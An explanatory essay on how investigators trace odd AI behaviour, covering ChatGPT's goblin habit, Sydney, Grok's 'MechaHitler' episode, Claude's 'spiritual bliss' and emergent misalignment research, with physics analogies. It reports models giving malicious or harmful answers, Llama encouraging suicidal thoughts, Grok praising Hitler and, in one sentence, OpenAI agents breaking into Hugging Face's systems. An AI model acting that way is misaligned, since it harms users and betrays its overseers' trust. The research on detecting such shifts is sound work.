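On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT started writing nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes an invitation to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type." OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an update intended to improve the service. A language model represents tokens as numbers, and the update introduced a bug in the step that chooses those numbers. The bug was unrelated to the model's training. On some configurations of graphics chips,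 the programs that run the model calculated slightly wrong numbers, which corresponded to the wrong words.

OpenAI announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m. and said seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. By 7:14 the next morning, ChatGPT was operating normally. The goblins took months to trace, partly because they had increased gradually over several releases, whereas the nonsense began abruptly on the day of an update and was clearly not a matter of style.

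Anthropic had a harder time in August and September 2025 because three faults overlapped. The first, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's AI chips (TPUs) began to give high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and some code had syntax errors. At about the same time, a code change exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for those chips. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the third fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for nearly two weeks.

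Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. According to the postmortem, the routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% on August 31.

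Users' experiences also differed widely. A conversation that went to the wrong server was likely to stay there, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, but that the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud platform. Two other faults caused different symptoms in different models, so the complaints together did not point to any single cause. Anthropic also denied that it had made the models worse on purpose, saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

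### What investigators need to find a cause

Outputs that a computer can count are much easier to trace. A simple search finds "goblin," and a slightly more complex one finds Thai characters in a reply to an English question. Neither would find an answer that is only slightly worse than usual, and Anthropic's routing error went uninvestigated for about three weeks. Counting also narrows the question being investigated. Users of GPT-5.1 had complained that it was overfamiliar, but in its explanation OpenAI accounted for a few words and did not return to that complaint.

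Counts are informative when there is something to compare them with. OpenAI compared Nerdy responses with all others, rewarded outputs with other outputs for the same task, and training with and without the prompt. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also compared several models, but with only ten responses to each prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature whose name starts with G, and ten conversations about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins. The post mistakenly treated these results as evidence against a training artifact. Most of its prompts asked for a single word, while the habit appeared in metaphors, and a sample of ten can easily miss a habit that is obvious across millions of conversations.

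Investigators also need records from before anyone suspected a problem. OpenAI had kept outputs from reinforcement learning, so it could compare how its reward signals scored them. Without those records, it would have known that goblins were concentrated in one personality but not that a reward favored them. OpenAI staff lost this kind of evidence when they erased the agents' message board in July 2026. If the fault is in the servers, a dated list of server changes may be more useful than training records, because engineers can check what changed just before the complaints began.

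### Why goblins?

OpenAI has good evidence that a reward signal favored creature words and reasonable evidence that the habit of using them spread from there. It has not explained why the signal favored creatures over other things that would suit a playful style, such as pirates or puns.

ChatGPT also used the words before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) found "gremlin" in the blogger's own chats from November 23, 2024, when the model was GPT-4o, and quite often by the following spring. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before it first noticed. One person's chats cannot show how common the word was, but they suggest that the Nerdy reward amplified an existing habit. Ace Linguist noticed the creatures in casual conversation and never in Codex, where the blogger always wrote in an authoritative tone. The post suggests that the habit came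 from Tumblr, a social network whose users like to call themselves gremlins and goblins. OpenAI reportedly made a deal in 2024 to train on Tumblr data, though Ace Linguist could not establish which models used it.

OpenAI argued that if ChatGPT's goblin references came from a broad internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across its personalities. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because internet culture may still have supplied the vocabulary. That seems right, since pretraining could have taught the model that playful people online talk about goblins, and the reward could then have made it talk that way far more often. The concentration in one personality is evidence about the reward, but it doesn't establish where the words came from.

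Other guesses involve the people who rate responses or the habits of programmers. Before OpenAI published its findings, the writer Scott Alexander suggested that a few raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. He was right about training, but OpenAI has not said whether human raters were involved. Programmers have long joked about creatures inside their machines, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome that collects the characters a user types. "Gremlin" is also an old word for a mysterious technical fault. These traditions could explain why a coding tool mentions gremlins, but they explain its mentions of pigeons less well.

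Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist, calls the recurring mentions of goblins an "attractor," a pattern of behavior that a model tends to return to. He distinguishes this from a persona because the model kept talking about goblins without taking on the character of one. The term describes the habit's persistence but doesn't explain why it involved creatures.

Later models may not show what caused the goblins, because OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered out creature words, and the filter alone could make goblins rarer whatever the cause. A more revealing experiment would keep the reward and remove only the creature words from the training data. If the signal favored playful metaphors in general, the model should then use some other stock image in place of goblins.

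## Persona shifts and how far they are understood

The goblin habit changed ChatGPT's vocabulary but not its apparent values. In a persona shift, the character a model presents also changes, including what it seems to want or believe, though neither the user nor the developer asked for the change.

Role-play differs from a persona shift because someone requests it, and the model usually keeps its own identity while playing the part. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and then asked its name. It replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they repeated the test with the same instruction but altered the model's internal activity, it lost its trained identity and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

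A change of tone is more superficial than a persona shift. A chatbot that becomes curt after an update may still give the same advice in fewer words. An investigator can check this with questions that reveal values, such as one about people who take credit for others' work. If the answers from before and after the update differ only in wording, the persona has not shifted.

### Sydney and the five-turn limit

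Just over a week after Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot, Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that users found it moody. When one user asked it several questions and then said they were a journalist, the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry."

On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* gives the company's reason, which was that long sessions tend to "confuse the underlying chat model." Microsoft also admitted that it "didn't fully envision" some of the ways people were using the chatbot, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*

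Microsoft later relaxed the limits. By then, Bing Chat refused to discuss anything personal, including "Who is Sydney?" and even "How are you?", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft also planned a setting to let users choose between precise and creative replies.

The five-turn limit was a sensible emergency measure, since Microsoft could apply it at once to a product that was upsetting people. But its success would not show that the length of conversations had caused the outbursts. People tend to ask a chatbot probing questions about itself later in a conversation, so a short limit also prevents many of those questions. To separate the two causes, Microsoft would have had to compare long conversations about ordinary subjects with short ones about the chatbot's feelings.

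### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI reversed it and promised more checks. The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts have since appeared on the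 code-sharing site GitHub.

If xAI's account is correct, Grok looked obsessed in the May episode because it was following an instruction that its readers could not see, not because its persona had shifted. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a better chance of checking such an explanation.

The episode of July 8, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," is harder to classify. xAI traced it to an update the previous night that added outdated instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company temporarily disabled the chatbot, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

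xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be true of what changed on July 7, but a prompt's effect depends on the model, and the same instructions might have made another model merely rude. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed as well. The update explains when the episode happened, but not why the model took on a Nazi character in particular.

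The name "MechaHitler" also kept appearing after the faulty code was gone. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and sometimes found the meme. Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying it had adjusted the prompts to stop this. Someone who saw only the answer might have thought the Nazi persona had returned, when the model was repeating a search result about the earlier episode.

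### Claude's conversations with itself

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a shift that nobody had complained about. Staff connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and drifted toward poetry and mysticism. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji, or empty space to represent silence.

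Anthropic counted words and symbols in 200 such conversations. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage.

Claude also entered the "spiritual bliss" state in Anthropic's automated audits, where it had a specific task. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of them, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and Claude started by planning a network of darknet sites but ended with lines about a "gateless gate."

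Anthropic called the state "remarkably strong and unexpected" and said it had emerged without intentional training. The company offered no explanation for it, but published the set-up, the counts and sample transcripts, which gave other researchers enough detail to try the experiment themselves.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its later system card on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations for each of seven models. hugobowne, in *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, summarizes the most common topics:

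| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (talk as performance) | About 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier figure of 90 to 100%, which counted any exploration of consciousness or the models' own nature, even when it was not the main topic. The table suggests that the tendency to discuss consciousness depends on the model's generation, but it does not show which change in training was responsible.

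The state is not limited to Anthropic's models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, five times each. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled into spiritual or symbolic language within the first half of the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not. The researchers suggest that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from any particular model, but the model must matter too, since three of the seven mostly did not reach it in the same kind of dialogue.

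Most models also refused harmful requests more often after such a conversation. This may have little to do with mysticism, because a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

One proposed cause is self-reference. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably described subjective experiences when prompts kept them focused on their own processing. Two copies of Claude with no task may keep each other focused in the same way. The explanation fits the open-ended conversations better than the audits, which began with other subjects.

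### Training on insecure code

Researchers understand more about emergent misalignment, a persona shift that they can produce on purpose. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw.

Comparison experiments make the effect hard to explain as ordinary damage from fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on flawed code presented with an educational purpose, such as a lesson on security. The second comparison is more informative because the code was nearly identical to the code that produced the effect, and only the apparent intent differed.

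The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. The 6% is the better guide to how widely the misalignment spread. Domingues and colleagues add that the rate also depends on the AI judge and on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned.

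### Finding a character inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. If the numbers tend to change in the same way whenever a model acts maliciously, researchers can measure how far they move in that direction during a new reply.

Anthropic's "persona vectors," introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, are directions of this kind. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For evil, the researchers collected one group of responses under a prompt that asked for evil behavior and another under a prompt that asked for kindness. They then subtracted one average from the other:

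persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for evil responses and (1, −1) for kind ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A reply with activity (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2 in the evil direction. If the same prompt produced activity of (5, 5) after fine-tuning, the score would be (5 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 7, a sign that the model had become more like the evil examples. Subtracting the vector once would restore the original activity, (5 − 3, 5 − 4) = (2, 1). Adding it to the original model's activity would change (2, 1) to (5, 5). A real layer may have more than 5,000 numbers. A large enough change in any direction can make a model incoherent.

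In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found their directions without first choosing a trait to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at a time. They gave GPT-4o the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad code or bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activity to see which made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

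Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona." In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several other features were related to sarcasm. The researchers infer that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens characters from pretraining who would give such answers, and that the misalignment spreads because those characters also behave badly in other ways.

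The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching the feature could have found the bad data before any test of the model's answers revealed a problem.

Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehavior they were looking for. When they ranked features without using the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features were still among the top 100. But they needed a test for misalignment to learn which features caused it. They do not know how well the method would work for misbehavior that nobody has identified.

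### Follow-ups and failures to replicate

Two studies from 2026 strengthen the case that these characters exist before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Adding a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

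In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small group of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

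Nadaf's result is less decisive than it looks from these numbers, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. A model that learns nothing from bad examples will not generalize from them either. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the comparison between ordinary and educational insecure code. Ordinary insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and educational insecure code to 4.5 to 8.0%, so the educational version looked slightly worse.

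Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the harmful training data. Questions closer to that data tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answer was. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

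They also found that a direction taken from one case may not work in another. After they fine-tuned the open model Olmo on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing a direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A laboratory that tried to repair a model with a direction from a different incident could therefore make it worse.

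Li and colleagues' comparison with deliberate role-play is weaker. They report almost no relationship between distance and evil, averaged across four models, when a prompt told the model to be evil. But the relationship was strong in Olmo and Gemma, in opposite directions (−0.66 and +0.69). In Olmo, the prompt and the fine-tuning produced nearly the same pattern. The study is good evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but Wang and colleagues had already found several features, and different kinds of misbehavior for different training data.

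Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the flagship models of the two largest families, showed it in both runs. Three more showed it in one run. Smaller models are still at risk, since training on bad medical or financial advice has misaligned models with 14 billion parameters.

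The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misalignment by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned.

Reversing the effect may be harder than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues almost completely removed the misalignment from GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, got a similar result in a smaller model with 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared. They also found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier researchers had linked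 to misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behavior.

### Which of the three cases the research explains

The experiments on insecure code do not directly explain Sydney, Grok or Claude's spiritual bliss, because they concern models whose weights changed during narrow fine-tuning. Sydney, Bing's chatbot, became angry during a conversation, when its weights were fixed, and xAI attributes both Grok episodes to instructions. Claude's training did change its weights, but Anthropic has not linked the spiritual bliss to any part of that training, and the behavior was not malicious.

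Research on drift within a conversation is closer to what happened with Sydney. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activity for these roles from the average for the models' normal behavior, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. They also had other AI models play users in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their normal character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

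The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in how far the next reply was from the Assistant persona. If Bing's chatbot worked similarly, a personal question might have shifted its persona as early as the second turn, while a long conversation about spreadsheets would have been fairly safe. Microsoft's later refusal of personal questions would then have addressed the cause more directly than the five-turn limit did.

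The same study suggests an explanation for Claude's spiritual bliss. Llama and Gemma spoke in mystical, poetic prose when pushed far from the Assistant, and conversations about an AI's own nature cause models to drift away from the Assistant. Two copies of Claude discussing their consciousness might therefore push each other steadily further from it. But Qwen3 32B often invented a human life when pushed the same way, whereas the larger Qwen3 235B reached spiritual bliss in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiment, so distance from the Assistant alone does not determine which character takes over. Lu and colleagues also did not test Claude.

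xAI gave a more specific account of what triggered Grok's behavior than Microsoft or Anthropic gave for their models. Researchers find persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, by using prompts to make the model act evil or kind. An instruction could therefore have changed Grok's persona, but nobody outside xAI has shown that its internal activity shifted along such a direction on July 8.

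A mechanism that can produce a behavior may not be what produced it in a particular case. Lu and colleagues came closer to establishing the cause in one conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress. The model moved away from the Assistant persona as the conversation went on, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the model's activity within the normal range on the axis that measures this shift, the harmful response did not appear. Across a larger set of prompts that used personas to elicit harmful answers, the same limit reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

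Anthropic could run this experiment on two copies of Claude, with a random direction for comparison, as Nadaf did. If the copies still ended in silence and spirals while their activity stayed close to the Assistant, drift along that axis would not explain this behavior. xAI could restore the outdated instructions one at a time to see which brought back "MechaHitler." Microsoft would need the February 2023 version of its model and the conversations in which Sydney appeared.

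## How physics, astronomy and atmospheric science test surprising results

Drug regulators and aviation authorities look for patterns in thousands of weak reports, whereas physicists sometimes have to assess a single result that looks very strong and contradicts what they thought they knew. It could be a discovery, a coincidence or the product of faulty equipment. AI developers have to consider the same possibilities when a model does something bizarre in a test.

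### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent beams of them 730 km through the Earth to OPERA, a detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, which the theory of relativity does not allow. They seemed to exceed the speed of light by 25 parts in a million, whereas much lower-energy neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched it to within two parts in a billion.

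The team estimated a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, which covers errors in equipment and method. The combined uncertainty is √(6.9² + 7.4²) = 10.1 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early by 60.7 / 10.1 = 6.0 standard deviations (6 sigma). If the estimates were right, chance would make neutrinos look that early in about one in a billion experiments.

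The OPERA physicists spent months looking for a mistake in their measurement of neutrino flight time. They measured the distance the neutrinos traveled to within 20 centimeters, had Swiss and German metrology institutes check the link between the clocks, and kept the result hidden from themselves until they settled on a method. When they found no fault, they published the result and wrote that they "deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation." CERN's press release, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, which was later updated, called for independent measurements.

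The first repetition seemed to confirm the result. CERN had been sending protons to make the neutrinos in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, so nobody knew exactly when a particular neutrino had been produced. In October and November it sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and OPERA matched 20 neutrinos to their pulses and found that they still arrived early. This ruled out an error in the statistical method, but the test used the same clock, so it could not reveal a fault in it.

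In December the team remeasured the delay in an 8.3 km optical fiber that carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to the underground clock. The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. Someone had not plugged the cable in properly, so less light got through and the electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the underground clock run late, so the neutrinos looked early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, made some neutrinos look up to 74 nanoseconds late, which partly offset the first error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was less than either the statistical or the systematic uncertainty.

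The 6 sigma figure did not account for the loose cable, because a significance figure reflects only the errors that researchers include in the calculation. The team had measured the fiber's delay to within 1 nanosecond, but had last done so before it collected the data.

ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, had its own timing system. In March 2012 its team reported that seven neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence of neutrino speed than OPERA's 15,000 because ICARUS did not depend on the faulty cable. By June, four experiments, including OPERA, had found the same speed.

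### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015 the two largest detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both recorded slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, or 800 times the mass of a proton. A new particle that decays into two photons would produce such an excess. ATLAS's excess had a local significance of 3.6 sigma and a global significance of 2.0 sigma, according to *Effective interpretations of a diphoton excess* (2015). The figures for CMS were 2.6 and 1.2.

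Local significance measures how unlikely an excess of that size would be at that particular mass. Global significance measures how unlikely it would be anywhere in the range searched. The ATLAS Collaboration's full analysis, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma and a global significance of 2.1 sigma. Chance would produce such an excess at that mass in about one search in 21,000, and somewhere in the range in about one in 56.

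ATLAS physicists calculated the global figure by simulating many experiments in which no new particle existed, finding the most striking bump in each, and comparing those bumps with the one in the real data. They also looked for errors in how the detector measured photons and found none.

Some theorists drew conclusions before more data arrived. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) combined the two excesses and called them "a strong evidence for new physics." The argument had some force because two detectors rarely produce a bump in the same place by chance, but ATLAS's data suggested a broad bump and CMS's a narrow one. There was no equipment fault to find, so only new data could settle the question. In the much larger 2016 dataset, neither detector showed a noticeable excess at 750 GeV. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) attributes the 2015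 excess to a statistical fluctuation that, given its global significance, was "not that unlikely."

### The look-elsewhere effect

Physicists call the gap between the two figures the look-elsewhere effect. The more places someone searches, the more likely it is that at least one of them will look remarkable by chance. If the places are independent, and each has a probability p of producing a false alarm, then all N stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^N, and

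global probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a bump would appear by chance in a given place once in 1,000 experiments. A search of 100 places then has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% chance of finding at least one such bump, and a search of 1,000 places has a 63% chance. ATLAS's correction was about as large as the formula gives for 370 independent places. Neighboring masses are not independent, so physicists prefer simulations to the formula.

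*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the field's usual 5-sigma threshold for a discovery partly to a 1968 survey, in which the physicist Rosenfeld estimated that his colleagues were inspecting at least 100,000 potential bumps in their data a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several 4-sigma bumps and hundreds of 3-sigma ones a year, but a 5-sigma bump only about once in 35 years.

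A program called GAME showed how easily experts could mistake random variation for a particle. It hid a physicist's real graph among 100 simulated graphs that contained no particle. The first physicist to use it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

It is often unclear how many places to count. A student who runs one search might correct only for that search, while the head of a laboratory could count hundreds. Grosso and colleagues point out that a 3-sigma bump that impresses the student may mean nothing to the head. They ask physicists to state which definition of "elsewhere" they used.

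### Searching AI transcripts for anything odd

The same arithmetic applies when engineers search a model's conversations without knowing what they want to find. Suppose they compare the frequency of 2,000 words before and after an update, and each word has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing to surge by accident. They should expect two false discoveries on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. OpenAI's first goblin count needed almost no correction for this, because a researcher had named "goblin" and "gremlin" before anyone counted.

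Hodoscope, the tool that maps agents' actions and colors the distinctive areas red, searches many areas, so some may turn red by chance, especially if each model has only a few runs. A team could adapt the idea behind GAME by repeatedly shuffling the models' names among the runs, redrawing the map each time and noting how red the reddest area usually gets. The team would have to assign the shuffled names to whole runs rather than individual actions, since the actions within a run are related.

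Grosso and colleagues regard a search for anything unusual as a screening tool, not a way to make discoveries. A promising anomaly should lead to a specific hypothesis, which physicists then test on independent data. AI developers can do the same by searching half of their models' conversations for anomalies and testing the resulting hypotheses on the other half.

An analyst running a screening search can also accept some false leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, common in genetics, limits the expected share of false leads among the findings that pass. The analyst sorts the N probabilities from smallest to largest, sets the limit for the kth at k/N times the chosen share, and keeps everything up to the last one that falls below its limit. For 1,000 words and a share of 10%, the first four limits are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004. If the four smallest probabilities are 0.00002, 0.00015,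 0.00028 and 0.0009, and no later one passes, the analyst follows up three words. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of even one false lead to 10%, would apply the limit of 0.0001 to every word and keep only the first. The procedure works when the test results are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

Correcting for the number of transcripts searched matters when someone picks one sinister sentence out of a million transcripts, because a model will occasionally write such a sentence by chance. It doesn't matter when a single record is conclusive. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the number of other transcripts the company had doesn't change that.

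### Microwave ovens and fast radio bursts

In 2007 astronomers reported the first known fast radio burst, a very short, bright radio pulse they had found in old records from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Thin gas in space delays low radio frequencies more than high ones, so a pulse from far away arrives as a sweep from high to low. This pulse, FRB 010724, had such a long sweep that it seemed to come from outside our galaxy.

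Astronomers then found that Parkes had recorded other signals with a similar sweep, which they named perytons. These appeared in all of the telescope's beams at once, as a signal from nearby would, and the published ones had all occurred during office hours. Most had a sweep within about 10% of the length of FRB 010724's, so some astronomers began to doubt that the burst had come from space. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018) lists meteors, aircraft and electrical discharges in the atmosphere among the guesses about what caused the perytons.

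*Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team found it. In December 2014 the observatory installed a monitor that recorded radio interference over a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope did. Three perytons appeared the next month, and each coincided with a signal at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, the range that microwave ovens use. A telescope in India was observing the same part of the sky during one of them and recorded nothing.

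The team ran the observatory's ovens with mugs of water inside. The first test produced one peryton, apparently from an oven in a shielded tower, but someone had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the same time. The second test produced none. In the third, the researchers opened the kitchen oven's door before it had finished heating, and three perytons appeared exactly when they opened it. Even then, opening the door early produced a peryton only about half the time. If the team had stopped after the second test, they might have wrongly ruled out the ovens.

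This explained the perytons, so Petroff and colleagues checked whether an oven could also have caused FRB 010724. The telescope had been pointing south, and its dish blocked the line from the kitchen to the receiver. The visitor center had another oven with a clear line to the receiver, but its perytons had much shorter sweeps, and the center was closed at 5:50 in the morning, when the burst arrived. The burst was also bright in only three beams. Unlike perytons, fast radio bursts in general occurred at all hours and followed the expected sweep precisely. The team concluded that FRB 010724 was probably genuine.

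One group of perytons remains partly unexplained. Sixteen appeared within seven minutes on June 23, 1998, many of them 22 seconds apart, which matches the kitchen oven's power cycle. The researchers suspect that a piece of foil caught in the door let the signals out, but they reported that they could not reproduce this.

Similar confusion is possible with AI. Grok 4 took the surname "MechaHitler" from a web search, but that harmless explanation does not apply to the earlier episode in which Grok praised Hitler.

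### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over their Halley Bay station was thinning drastically each spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring the same region since 1978. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* tells the popular story, in which NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to the records.

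Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a different account. The software calculated ozone amounts by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. In mid-1984, when NASA processed the data for October 1983, the software flagged so many values over Antarctica that staff noticed within hours.

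The NASA team first suspected the aging satellite but quickly ruled that out. They then compared its readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone, about twice the satellite's figure. The station's readings were wrong, presumably because of an operator's mistake, and its managers later withdrew them. Halley Bay's correct readings were not in the international archive, so NASA had to wait until new South Pole data in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's readings. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, but Farman and his colleagues published first.

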